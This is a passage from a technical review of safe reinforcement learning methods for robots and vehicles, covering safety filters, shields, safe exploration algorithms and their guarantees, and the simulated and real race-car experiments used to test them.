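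The agent starts at 0. A learner that ignores the constraint proposes moving left, and the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which is staying put. This repeats at every step, so the agent stays at 0 forever, although moving right would have been safe and earned a reward of 1 each step.

Whether this happens depends on how the learner trains. Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear paper, which came out before the objection, treats the machine and the filter as one "safe system" that the learner controls. Proposals to move left or stay both leave the agent at 0 with no reward, while a proposal to move right earns a reward of 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tries all three proposals will learn to go right. The counterexample is therefore a problem for learners that plan or train without the filter.

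Training on the filtered system can still be slow. When the filter turns proposals of 2.5, 3 and 4 m/s² into the same 2.28 m/s², the learner gets identical results and cannot tell which way to change its policy. It may also keep pushing against the edge of the safe region, making the command switch rapidly. In their paper on linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest giving the learner an explicit description of the edge so that it can avoid this.

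Koller and colleagues address this by planning the two trajectories jointly, so that the agent looks for the best safe first action instead of the nearest one. With a one-step horizon this solves the example, because moving right is the only safe action that yields a reward. With a longer horizon it can fail, because their published planning problem applies the constraints only to the return plan, so the performance trajectory can enter unsafe states after its first action.

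Suppose the performance trajectory covers three steps without discounting. Staying at 0 now, then moving to −1 and remaining there, has a predicted reward of 4, while moving to +1 now and remaining there has a predicted reward of 3. The agent therefore stays at 0. It makes the same plan at each later step, so it gets stuck just as the filtered agent did.

The planner could fix this by sharing every action between the two trajectories, as Aswani and colleagues do, but then the return plan has to be as long as the performance trajectory. Alternatively, it could apply approximate constraints to the performance trajectory too. Those constraints would not need a guarantee, since the return plan already provides safety. They would only have to stop the agent from planning for rewards it can never collect.

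### A shield with a Gaussian process model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes a simpler filter, which it calls a shield. For each action the learner proposes, the shield predicts the effect of that action followed by N steps of a fixed linear backup controller. If the predicted ellipsoids contain no violation and the last one lies inside the safe region, the shield allows the learner's action. Otherwise the backup controller chooses the action for that step. The shield does not search for a return plan or for the nearest safe action. If its backup controller were full braking, it would brake the car in the case where Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter would only reduce the acceleration from 3 to 2.28 m/s².

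The same Gaussian process is also used to train the policy, a neural network, in short simulated runs that start from states the real system has visited. The shield is off in these runs, but a run ends as soon as the policy breaks a constraint. Ending the run discourages the policy from relying on unsafe rewards. In Koller and colleagues' example, moving left would earn a reward of 2 at most once before the run ended, so the policy does better by moving right in any run of more than two steps.

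The shield was tested on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation. The table shows the average total reward on four of the tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets where it was below 100 percent. DMPS, another shield, was given the exact dynamics and ran without noise. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit safety violations on average.

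| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Navigation past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

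On the cart-pole, the shielded agent lost most of its reward by staying safe. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the score came from the backup controller keeping the robot upright and collecting the survival bonus, not from learning. According to the paper, results depend on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the safe region, and verifying a large enough region for such robots remains an open problem.

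The perfect safety scores also apply only to the end of training. The agent violated constraints earlier, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. The algorithm also starts from random experience, so an engineer with a real machine would need a safe way to collect that initial data.

The shield's theorem bounds the chance of failure over a run by adding up the failure probabilities permitted at each step. For the hopping robot, a limit of 0.0001 per step gives at least a 90 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. This guarantee relies on the Gaussian approximation discussed earlier, which the paper checked by drawing 5,000 samples at each predicted step. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed the paper's tests. In the obstacle tasks, the predictions for every step from the twelfth onwards failed the skewness test, although the skewness was small.

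The ellipsoids are also smaller than the theorem requires. The paper sets their size using the normal distribution for a single variable, which gives about 4.3 standard deviations for a failure probability of 0.00001. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.1 percent of the normal distribution, over 100 times the intended amount. The check against any one flat boundary at one step still has the intended accuracy, but the theorem's claim about the whole ellipsoid does not hold.

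With 1,000 measurements, a single shield check on the cart-pole took 0.75 seconds for a recovery horizon of five steps and 6.5 seconds for 100 steps. Sampling 5,000 simulated runs took 6.9 and 116 seconds, respectively. The shield is faster than sampling but still much too slow for a real machine that needs dozens of commands per second.

### Learning the filter from data

All the methods so far require a backup controller and a safe region, and engineers often have neither for a complex robot. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that learns the filter as well as the policy. Engineers supply only a definition of failure and some initial data.

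Dyna-SAuR trains an ensemble of neural networks. The filter has to keep the system away from failures and also from states and actions where the networks disagree by more than a threshold. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the data so far.
2. Train the filter in simulated runs until it passes an evaluation.
3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, using both simulated and real experience.
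4. Add the real experience to the data.

As the data cover more of the state space, the networks agree in more places, and the next filter can allow more actions.

The filter is itself a reinforcement learning agent. In each state, it draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions and permits only those on one side. If the policy proposes an action on the wrong side, the robot takes the nearest permitted one. Eisele and colleagues describe the boundary with a vector v of length less than 1 and permit an action a when

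w · a ≥ (2‖v‖ − 1) · ‖w‖₁, with w = v/‖v‖,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The direction of v determines which side the filter permits, and its length determines how strict the filter is. For a motor with commands from −1 to 1, v = 0.1 permits everything from −0.8 upwards, while v = 0.9 permits only commands of at least 0.8.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system stays in safe, familiar states, and a large penalty when the system leaves them. A further penalty on the length of v discourages unnecessary strictness. Many simulated runs begin in states from which earlier runs failed, because the filter needs the most training there. Others begin in states from high-reward runs, where an overcautious filter would do the most harm. Because the control policy trains with the filter in place, it can learn how the filter changes its actions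 and avoid getting stuck.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal close to its physical limits, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. During training, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three comparison methods: PPO-Lagrangian, an earlier method that learns its filter through direct interaction, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per seed.

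Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. The learner without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR performed well but stopped improving, and its familiar territory grew much less than on the cart-pole. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not yet expand that territory efficiently when there are many state variables.

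These are the strongest results in this line of work for a system as complex as the walker, but they do not guarantee safety on the real system. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever the ensemble is confident, so the filter can miss a mistake that all the networks share. Each method also started with the same amount of initial experience, so the results do not show how to gather that experience safely.

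### What each arrangement requires and costs

The methods fall into three arrangements: one plan that two models evaluate, two plans that share an action, and a separate filter.

| | One plan, two models (Aswani and colleagues) | Two plans, shared first action (Koller and colleagues) | Separate filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must trust | A fixed linear model and its maximum error | A learned model's confidence bound, plus a safe region and backup controller | The filter's model and error bound, plus a safe region and backup controller |
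| What the computer does at each step | Optimizes one plan under linear constraints | Optimizes two plans, recalculating the Gaussian process's uncertainty along both | Runs the learner, then looks for a return plan close to its action |
| What performance is lost | Margins stay the same however much the agent learns | The agent is cautious until its model improves, and may wait for rewards it can't safely reach | Depends on whether the learner trains with the filter |

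The first arrangement relies least on the learned model and most on prior knowledge. It suits machines that behave almost linearly, since otherwise W becomes too large to leave the controller much freedom. Because every plan that satisfies the linear constraints is safe, the controller can stop optimizing at any time and use the best plan it has found. A slow or inaccurate performance model can therefore worsen performance but not compromise safety.

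SafeMPC can become less restrictive as it learns, but it has to solve the hardest problem at each step, and its planner needs a cost function it can calculate in advance. A filter works with learners that don't plan at all, so it is the practical choice for a neural network policy. The two 2026 methods reduce online planning further. The Gaussian process shield checks one fixed return plan, but intervenes more heavily as a result. Dyna-SAuR moves most of the computation into training, so at run time it only evaluates its trained networks and finds the nearest permitted action.

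Both of the 2026 methods use a single learned model to train the policy and to verify its actions. They therefore lack the protection that Aswani and colleagues demonstrated when they made their quadrotor learn a wrong model. An error that makes a dangerous manoeuvre look rewarding can also make it look safe, so training pushes the policy towards actions that the check wrongly approves. Engineers could reduce this risk by verifying actions with a second model that has its own error bound, even if that model is cruder and permits fewer actions.

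## Exploring enough to find a good policy

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every constraint but learns nothing, and a car that does move can also stop learning. Suppose a car can reach its destination in 60 seconds on a paved road or in 40 seconds on a gravel road. It has never braked on gravel, so it can't verify a return plan there. If it always follows the fastest plan it can verify, it takes the paved road every time and learns nothing about gravel. Before it could use the gravel road, it would have to brake gently on the first few metres, which takes time and earns no reward.

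An ordinary reinforcement learning agent explores to find reward. A safe agent must also explore to enlarge the set of policies it can verify as safe, because the best policy may lie outside the set it starts with. According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), standard exploration methods do not address this second need.

The common approach combines pessimism about safety with optimism about information. A plan must satisfy the constraints under every model consistent with the data, but it needs to be informative under only one.

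### Safe under every model, informative under one

The car is 30 m from a wall and moving at 10 m/s. The goal is to accelerate for one second and still be able to stop before the wall. The car's data put the braking deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s², and the true value is 5.

| Braking deceleration | Strongest acceleration that leaves room to stop |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (weakest permitted) | 2.28 m/s² |
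| 5 m/s² (true) | 3.51 m/s² |
| 6 m/s² (strongest permitted) | 4.58 m/s² |

Accelerations up to 2.28 m/s² are safe under every permitted model, and those between 2.28 and 4.58 m/s² might be safe. The agent can ignore anything higher, which is unsafe under every permitted model. If braking tests narrow the range of possible braking rates to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the two limits move to 3.28 and 3.73 m/s².

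Prajapat and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole policies in an algorithm called SageDynX. Policies that are safe under every permitted model are a subset of the truly safe ones, which are a subset of those that are safe under at least one permitted model. Exploration enlarges the first set and shrinks the last. Each exploratory plan has to meet two conditions:

- Under every permitted model, it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe region.
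- Under at least one permitted model, it reaches a state and action where the confidence interval is still wider than a chosen threshold.

### Why a missed target still gives data

In SafeMDP and similar methods, the agent chooses where to measure and then goes there. An agent with unknown dynamics can't do this reliably, because it doesn't know exactly where its commands will take it.

Suppose the car wants to test its brakes at 14 m/s, and under one permitted model the motor is strong enough to reach that speed within the plan. If this model is right, the car gains information from the brake test. If the car reaches only 12 m/s, it misses the test but learns that its motor is weaker than in the model.

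To turn this into a guarantee, Prajapat and colleagues use two thresholds for the width of the confidence interval, 2βσ. A measurement counts as informative if the width there is at least θ. The planner has to aim for a place where the width is at least

Θ = θ + L_w S (θ + w̄), where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹.

H is the number of steps in the plan and w̄ is the largest possible disturbance. L limits how fast the true dynamics can separate two nearby states, and L_w limits how fast the width changes from one state to another.

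Suppose, for contradiction, that the width was below θ at every point the car visited. The model was then accurate along the whole path, so the car stayed within S(θ + w̄) of its planned path. The width at the planned target was at least Θ, so at the matching point on the real path it was at least Θ − L_w S(θ + w̄), which equals θ. This contradicts the assumption, so the car made at least one informative measurement.

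### Replanning without going back

In the simplest version of the method, the agent completes each plan, returns to the safe region, updates its model and plans again. It stops when no plan meets both conditions. By then it has learned about everything it can safely reach, including much that is irrelevant to its task.

SageDynX saves time by having the agent follow a plan only until it has made an informative measurement, then update its model and plan again from wherever it is. As in SafeMPC, the unused part of the old plan remains a valid return plan, so the agent can go from one measurement to the next without stopping. If the planner finds nothing informative within reach, the agent returns to the safe region and searches from there. The proof needs this step, but Prajapat and colleagues say it typically does not occur in practice.

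Second, the agent stops exploring when learning more could barely increase its reward. To judge this, it takes the highest reward that any possibly safe policy could earn under any permitted model and compares it with the reward it can already guarantee using a policy verified as safe.

In the car example, suppose the agent earns one point per metre covered during the second of acceleration. Before the braking tests, it can guarantee 11.14 points and could earn at most 12.29. After them, it can guarantee 11.64 and could earn at most 11.87. If the agent tolerates a gap of 0.25 between these two figures, it now stops testing, even though it still doesn't know exactly how strong its brakes are. The best truly safe acceleration would earn 11.75 points, which is 0.12 more than the agent gets by stopping here.

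While exploring, the agent can use any objective to choose its plans. One option is to look for informative states close to the path that would be best under the optimistic model, so that a car, for example, tests its brakes at speeds it might later drive.

### How long exploration takes

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent satisfies its constraints at every step, stops exploring after at most n* model updates, and then has a near-optimal policy. The policy's expected reward falls short of the best available by at most a constant multiple of ε, a tolerance the engineers choose. The researchers describe this as the first such result for unknown dynamics without resets.

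"Best available" here means best among policies that stay at least ε away from every constraint and that the agent can approach through a continuous series of safe policies, which excludes disconnected safe regions. The comparison counts reward over a single planning horizon, not long-run performance.

The limit n* is the largest integer for which

n* / (β²γ) ≤ C / θ²,

where γ is the largest information gain that the measurements could provide and C depends on the horizon and the noise. The limit is finite because every update includes at least one informative measurement, and the total uncertainty that measurements can remove grows too slowly to supply such measurements forever.

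The bound can nevertheless be enormous. Errors may grow at every step of a plan, so the agent has to learn the dynamics much more precisely than ε. If there is no noise and the policy's action changes no faster than the state, the proof requires ε to be greater than 4SΘ. With L_w = 0.1, this gives the following ratios of ε to θ:

| L + L_w | 10-step plan | 31-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
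| 1.2 | 373 | about 811,000 |

In the first row, nearby states move closer together, and a longer horizon barely changes the bound. In the second row, they move apart, and going from 10 to 31 steps multiplies the bound by nearly five million through the 1/θ² factor in n* alone. The other terms grow as well. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that the bound in their analysis grows exponentially with the horizon when L is greater than 1. They used 31-step plans in their experiments.

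Noise also limits how small ε can be. In the 10-step example with L + L_w = 1.2, ε must be at least 270 times the largest disturbance, so a disturbance of only 0.001 requires a margin of at least 0.27 from every constraint.

The theorem also requires more of the safe region than earlier methods do. The agent must be able to move between any two states in the region without leaving it, and its model must already be accurate to within θ there. For a car, a region of slow driving might qualify, but the set of all standstill states would not, because the car can't move between positions at zero speed.

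Could another algorithm do much better? For the squared-exponential kernel and d state components, Prajapat and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a comparable guarantee needs a number of measurements on the order of

(σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2),

where σ is now the noise level and B is the norm bound. SageDynX needs on the order of (1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(2d). They conclude that it is close to optimal for this kernel, with a larger gap for Matérn kernels.

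The bounds are close only in how they scale as ε shrinks. For a drone with six state components, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, their logarithmic factors differ by a factor of about 930,000. The lower bound comes from a special case in which the next state depends only on the action. Errors can't build up over several steps there, so the bound doesn't show whether exponential growth with the horizon is avoidable.

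### A simulated drone and car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a drone tracing a heart-shaped path in wind and a car following an elliptical track. Both were simulated.

| | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 4 |
| Commands | 2 thrusts | Steering and throttle |
| Features with unknown coefficients | 21 | 9 |
| Time step | 100 ms | 60 ms |
| Data at the start | A coarse grid across the permitted range | 64 points near the starting state |

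The SageDynX experiments measured regret as the distance between the agent's position and that of an agent that knew the dynamics perfectly, added up over time. One baseline never learned, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. Over 10 random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either baseline on both tasks, and no constraint violations were observed. Computing one plan for the car took 32 ms on average, about half the time available.

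The results show that exploring while doing the task can reduce performance much less than exploring first. The size of the advantage depends partly on the baseline, which ignored the drone's path for 500 steps, the path's full length.

The tests were also easier than the general problem in the theorem, because the agent had to learn only a few coefficients instead of an arbitrary function. The planner used 15 sampled models and left out the safety margin that the sampling theory requires. Prajapat and colleagues instead adjusted the number of samples until the samples described the reachable set well enough for the planner to satisfy the constraints. This is reasonable in a simulator, but engineers could not tune the number this way on a real machine, where using too few samples could cause a crash.

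### Training a policy between episodes

SageDynX solves an optimization problem at every step, which becomes difficult when the state includes data such as a camera image. ActSafe instead trains a policy between episodes, and someone resets the system at the start of each episode. ActSafe uses the expected-cost criterion, with a fixed budget per episode.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. For a fixed number of episodes, ignore the reward. Among policies that meet the budget under every permitted model, choose the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states, judged by the most optimistic permitted model.
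2. Maximise the reward under the same pessimistic safety condition.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs meets the budget and the final policy is near-optimal among those the agent can reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times. The required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, which is far slower than exponential growth, but doubling the length still multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

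ActSafe avoids exponential growth by assuming Gaussian noise and constraining only the expected cost. Suppose two models predict next states 0.01 apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions overlap almost completely, so the expected future cost can differ by at most a tenth of a fixed maximum. Adding these differences over an episode gives polynomial growth. The argument doesn't help with a hard constraint, because the rare outcomes in which the distributions differ may be crashes.

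In tests with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the average model and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred costs, though both eventually earned more reward. These tests approximated the worst permitted model by taking the highest cost among random simulated runs, which does not bound the true worst case.

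For control from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent neural networks. Searching for the worst model was impractical, so they added a penalty to the cost at each step:

penalised cost = cost + λ · (disagreement between the networks).

A suitable λ makes this a pessimistic estimate, but they set λ by hand. They also did not count violations during a 200,000-step warm-up, because a randomly initialised network cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

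They tested this version on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. The warm-up took up 4 percent of each run's 5 million steps. The budget was a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a "safe" robot could still touch hazards. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget far less than the three comparison methods, but it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA.

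Exploring for information mattered most when rewards were rare. On three tasks with no reward for getting closer to the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that only pursued reward, and it exceeded the budget once.

The constraint sped up learning on a cart-pole with rare rewards. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration, whereas an explorer without constraints needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the speedup to the safe explorer's smaller search space.

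### Starting from a cautious policy

ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward, so the agent may earn almost nothing while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that removes the separate exploration stage. SOOPER starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly. Engineers can obtain this policy from recorded data or an imperfect simulator.

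Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. For example, with a budget of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16. (The published version discounts later costs.) The prior policy plays the same role as the backup controller in a return plan, but the agent has to stay within a cost budget instead of satisfying constraints on every state.

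SOOPER also uses the prior policy in training. The agent practises in simulated runs of its learned model, and each run ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would go on to earn. If handing over is worth 30 points and a safe alternative is worth 40, the agent learns to choose the alternative. This keeps the agent from repeatedly proposing actions that its filter rejects.

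Exploration comes from a bonus for visiting uncertain states, added to the reward in these simulated runs. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows at most in proportion to

γ^(7/2) · √N,

where γ is the maximum information gain. If γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode tends to zero. The agent therefore can't perform badly for most of its training, as it could under ActSafe's guarantee.

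The prior policy must satisfy the budget under every model permitted at the start. Its expected future cost from every state, including states it would never reach by itself, must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A prior policy that drives slowly but handles skids badly could fail the second condition, because a faster policy may get into skids that the prior policy never encountered.

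The theoretical penalty that makes the cost estimate pessimistic is also very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state components, β = 5, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the formula gives a multiplier of about 15,000. Even where the model's standard deviation is 0.001, each step would add a penalty 15 times the maximum cost. An agent with that penalty would hand control to its prior policy almost everywhere until it had a lot of data.

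In experiments, Wendl and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and five random seeds. They trained prior policies in simulations with altered dynamics, then continued training with the correct dynamics on five tasks. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when learning from small grayscale images and when starting from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps.

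SOOPER was then used to train a real remote-controlled race car, sending it 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and its prior policy came from a physics simulator. Delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made the car harder to control. By the end of training, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. This is stronger evidence than another simulation, because the agent had to handle differences between the simulator and the car.

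### Exploration as a constraint

Exploration bonuses are hard to tune. Suppose policy A would earn 10 points and provide 1 unit of information, while policy B would earn 6 points and provide 3 units. With a bonus of 1 point per unit, A scores higher, 11 to 9. With a bonus of 3 points per unit, B scores higher, 15 to 13. If an engineer then rescales the rewards so that A earns 100 and B earns 60 but leaves the bonus at 3, A scores higher again, 103 to 69.

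Vignola and colleagues require a minimum amount of information instead. Before each episode, their algorithm, SBSRL, looks for the policy with the highest reward under the average model, subject to two conditions:

- Under every sampled model, the expected cost is at most the budget minus a safety margin.
- The model's standard deviations, added up along the expected path, come to at least a threshold.

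With a threshold of 0.5 units, the agent chooses A, because A has a higher reward and provides enough information. With a threshold of 2, it has to choose B. Rescaling the rewards changes neither choice. When the policy with the highest reward already provides enough information, the second condition has no effect.

The agent also uses the condition to decide when to stop. If no safe policy can provide the required information, the model is accurate for all of them, and the agent can choose the one with the highest reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs meets the budget, the agent stops after finitely many episodes, and its final policy is within ε of the best it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

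The threshold in the theorem is

ε · (noise level) / (2GTβ),

where T is the episode length and G is the largest reward or cost in a single step. For T = 100, G = 1, β = 5, a noise level of 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 0.0001 for the whole episode, or a millionth per step. An agent that kept measuring at a single point would need about ten billion measurements to reduce the standard deviation there to a millionth. A real agent would therefore never reach this stopping point. In their pendulum test, Vignola and colleagues found that a higher threshold could make the agent learn faster.

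SBSRL was compared with ActSafe on simulated swing-up tasks, using Gaussian processes and five seeds. SBSRL met the budget in every episode on both the pendulum and the cart-pole and came close to the best possible reward. On the pendulum, it found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for the first three or five episodes. The exploration condition made little difference in the first episode because the highest-reward policy was already informative enough.

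A baseline that applied the cost limit only to the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. Averaging can hide a high cost predicted by one model. Suppose five models predict costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for a policy, and the limit is 0.5. The baseline accepts the policy because the average is 0.2, but SBSRL rejects it because one model predicts a cost above the limit.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a real race car at 60 commands per second, in this case to reach a goal behind an obstacle. To compensate for delays, they gave the agent its last five measurements at every step, 45 numbers in total. Over three seeds, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout and improved on the initial policy, which they had trained on recorded drives. A baseline that constrained only the ensemble's average cost estimate incurred higher costs during training. Three seeds are too few to estimate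 how often either method would fail, but the difference is in the same direction as in the simulations.

### What larger systems give up

The methods that handle images and real cars offer weaker guarantees than SageDynX:

| | SageDynX | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay within limits | Every state and action | Expected cost per episode | Expected discounted cost | Expected cost per episode |
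| How the system operates | One continuous run | Episodes with resets | Episodes with resets | Episodes with resets |
| What engineers supply | A safe region in which the agent can steer freely | At least one safe policy | A safe policy that is cautious from every state | A prior model and a policy that is safe under all dynamics within its error bound |
| Reward guarantee | Near-optimal over one planning horizon once exploration ends | Near-optimal final policy | Limited total loss during learning | Near-optimal final policy |
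| Most demanding test | Simulated drone with six state variables | Simulated robots with camera images | Real race car | Real race car |
| Source of uncertainty in that test | 15 sampled models | Disagreement between networks | Disagreement between networks | Five networks, checked separately |

**From every state to expected cost.** Because costs can't be negative, setting the budget to zero would turn the limit on expected cost into a hard constraint, but none of the three reward guarantees would remain useful. SBSRL needs an initial policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Under ActSafe's theorem, the safe set would not expand, and SOOPER would always use its prior policy.

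A small positive budget is possible, but it is hard to meet the conditions for it. If a collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.001 limits the chance of a collision to 0.1 percent per episode, but the risk still adds up over many episodes. For 100-step episodes with four state components and a noise level of 0.1, SBSRL's theorem would also require one of the sampled models to match the true dynamics to within five billionths.

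**From continuous operation to episodes.** After each run, someone has to put the race car back at its starting position. This reset also makes safety easier, because every episode begins where the agent already knows a safe policy. In continuous operation, a new policy could leave the car somewhere from which no known policy is safe. The return plan in SageDynX is meant to prevent this. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both leave learning without resets to future work.

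The proofs for all four methods assume an error bound that holds everywhere with a stated probability. The neural network versions use an ensemble instead, and neither measuring disagreement between its networks nor checking each network separately, as SBSRL does, provides such a bound. SageDynX does not use an ensemble, but its simulations also did not meet the proof's conditions, because they left out the margin needed to rely safely on a finite set of sampled models.
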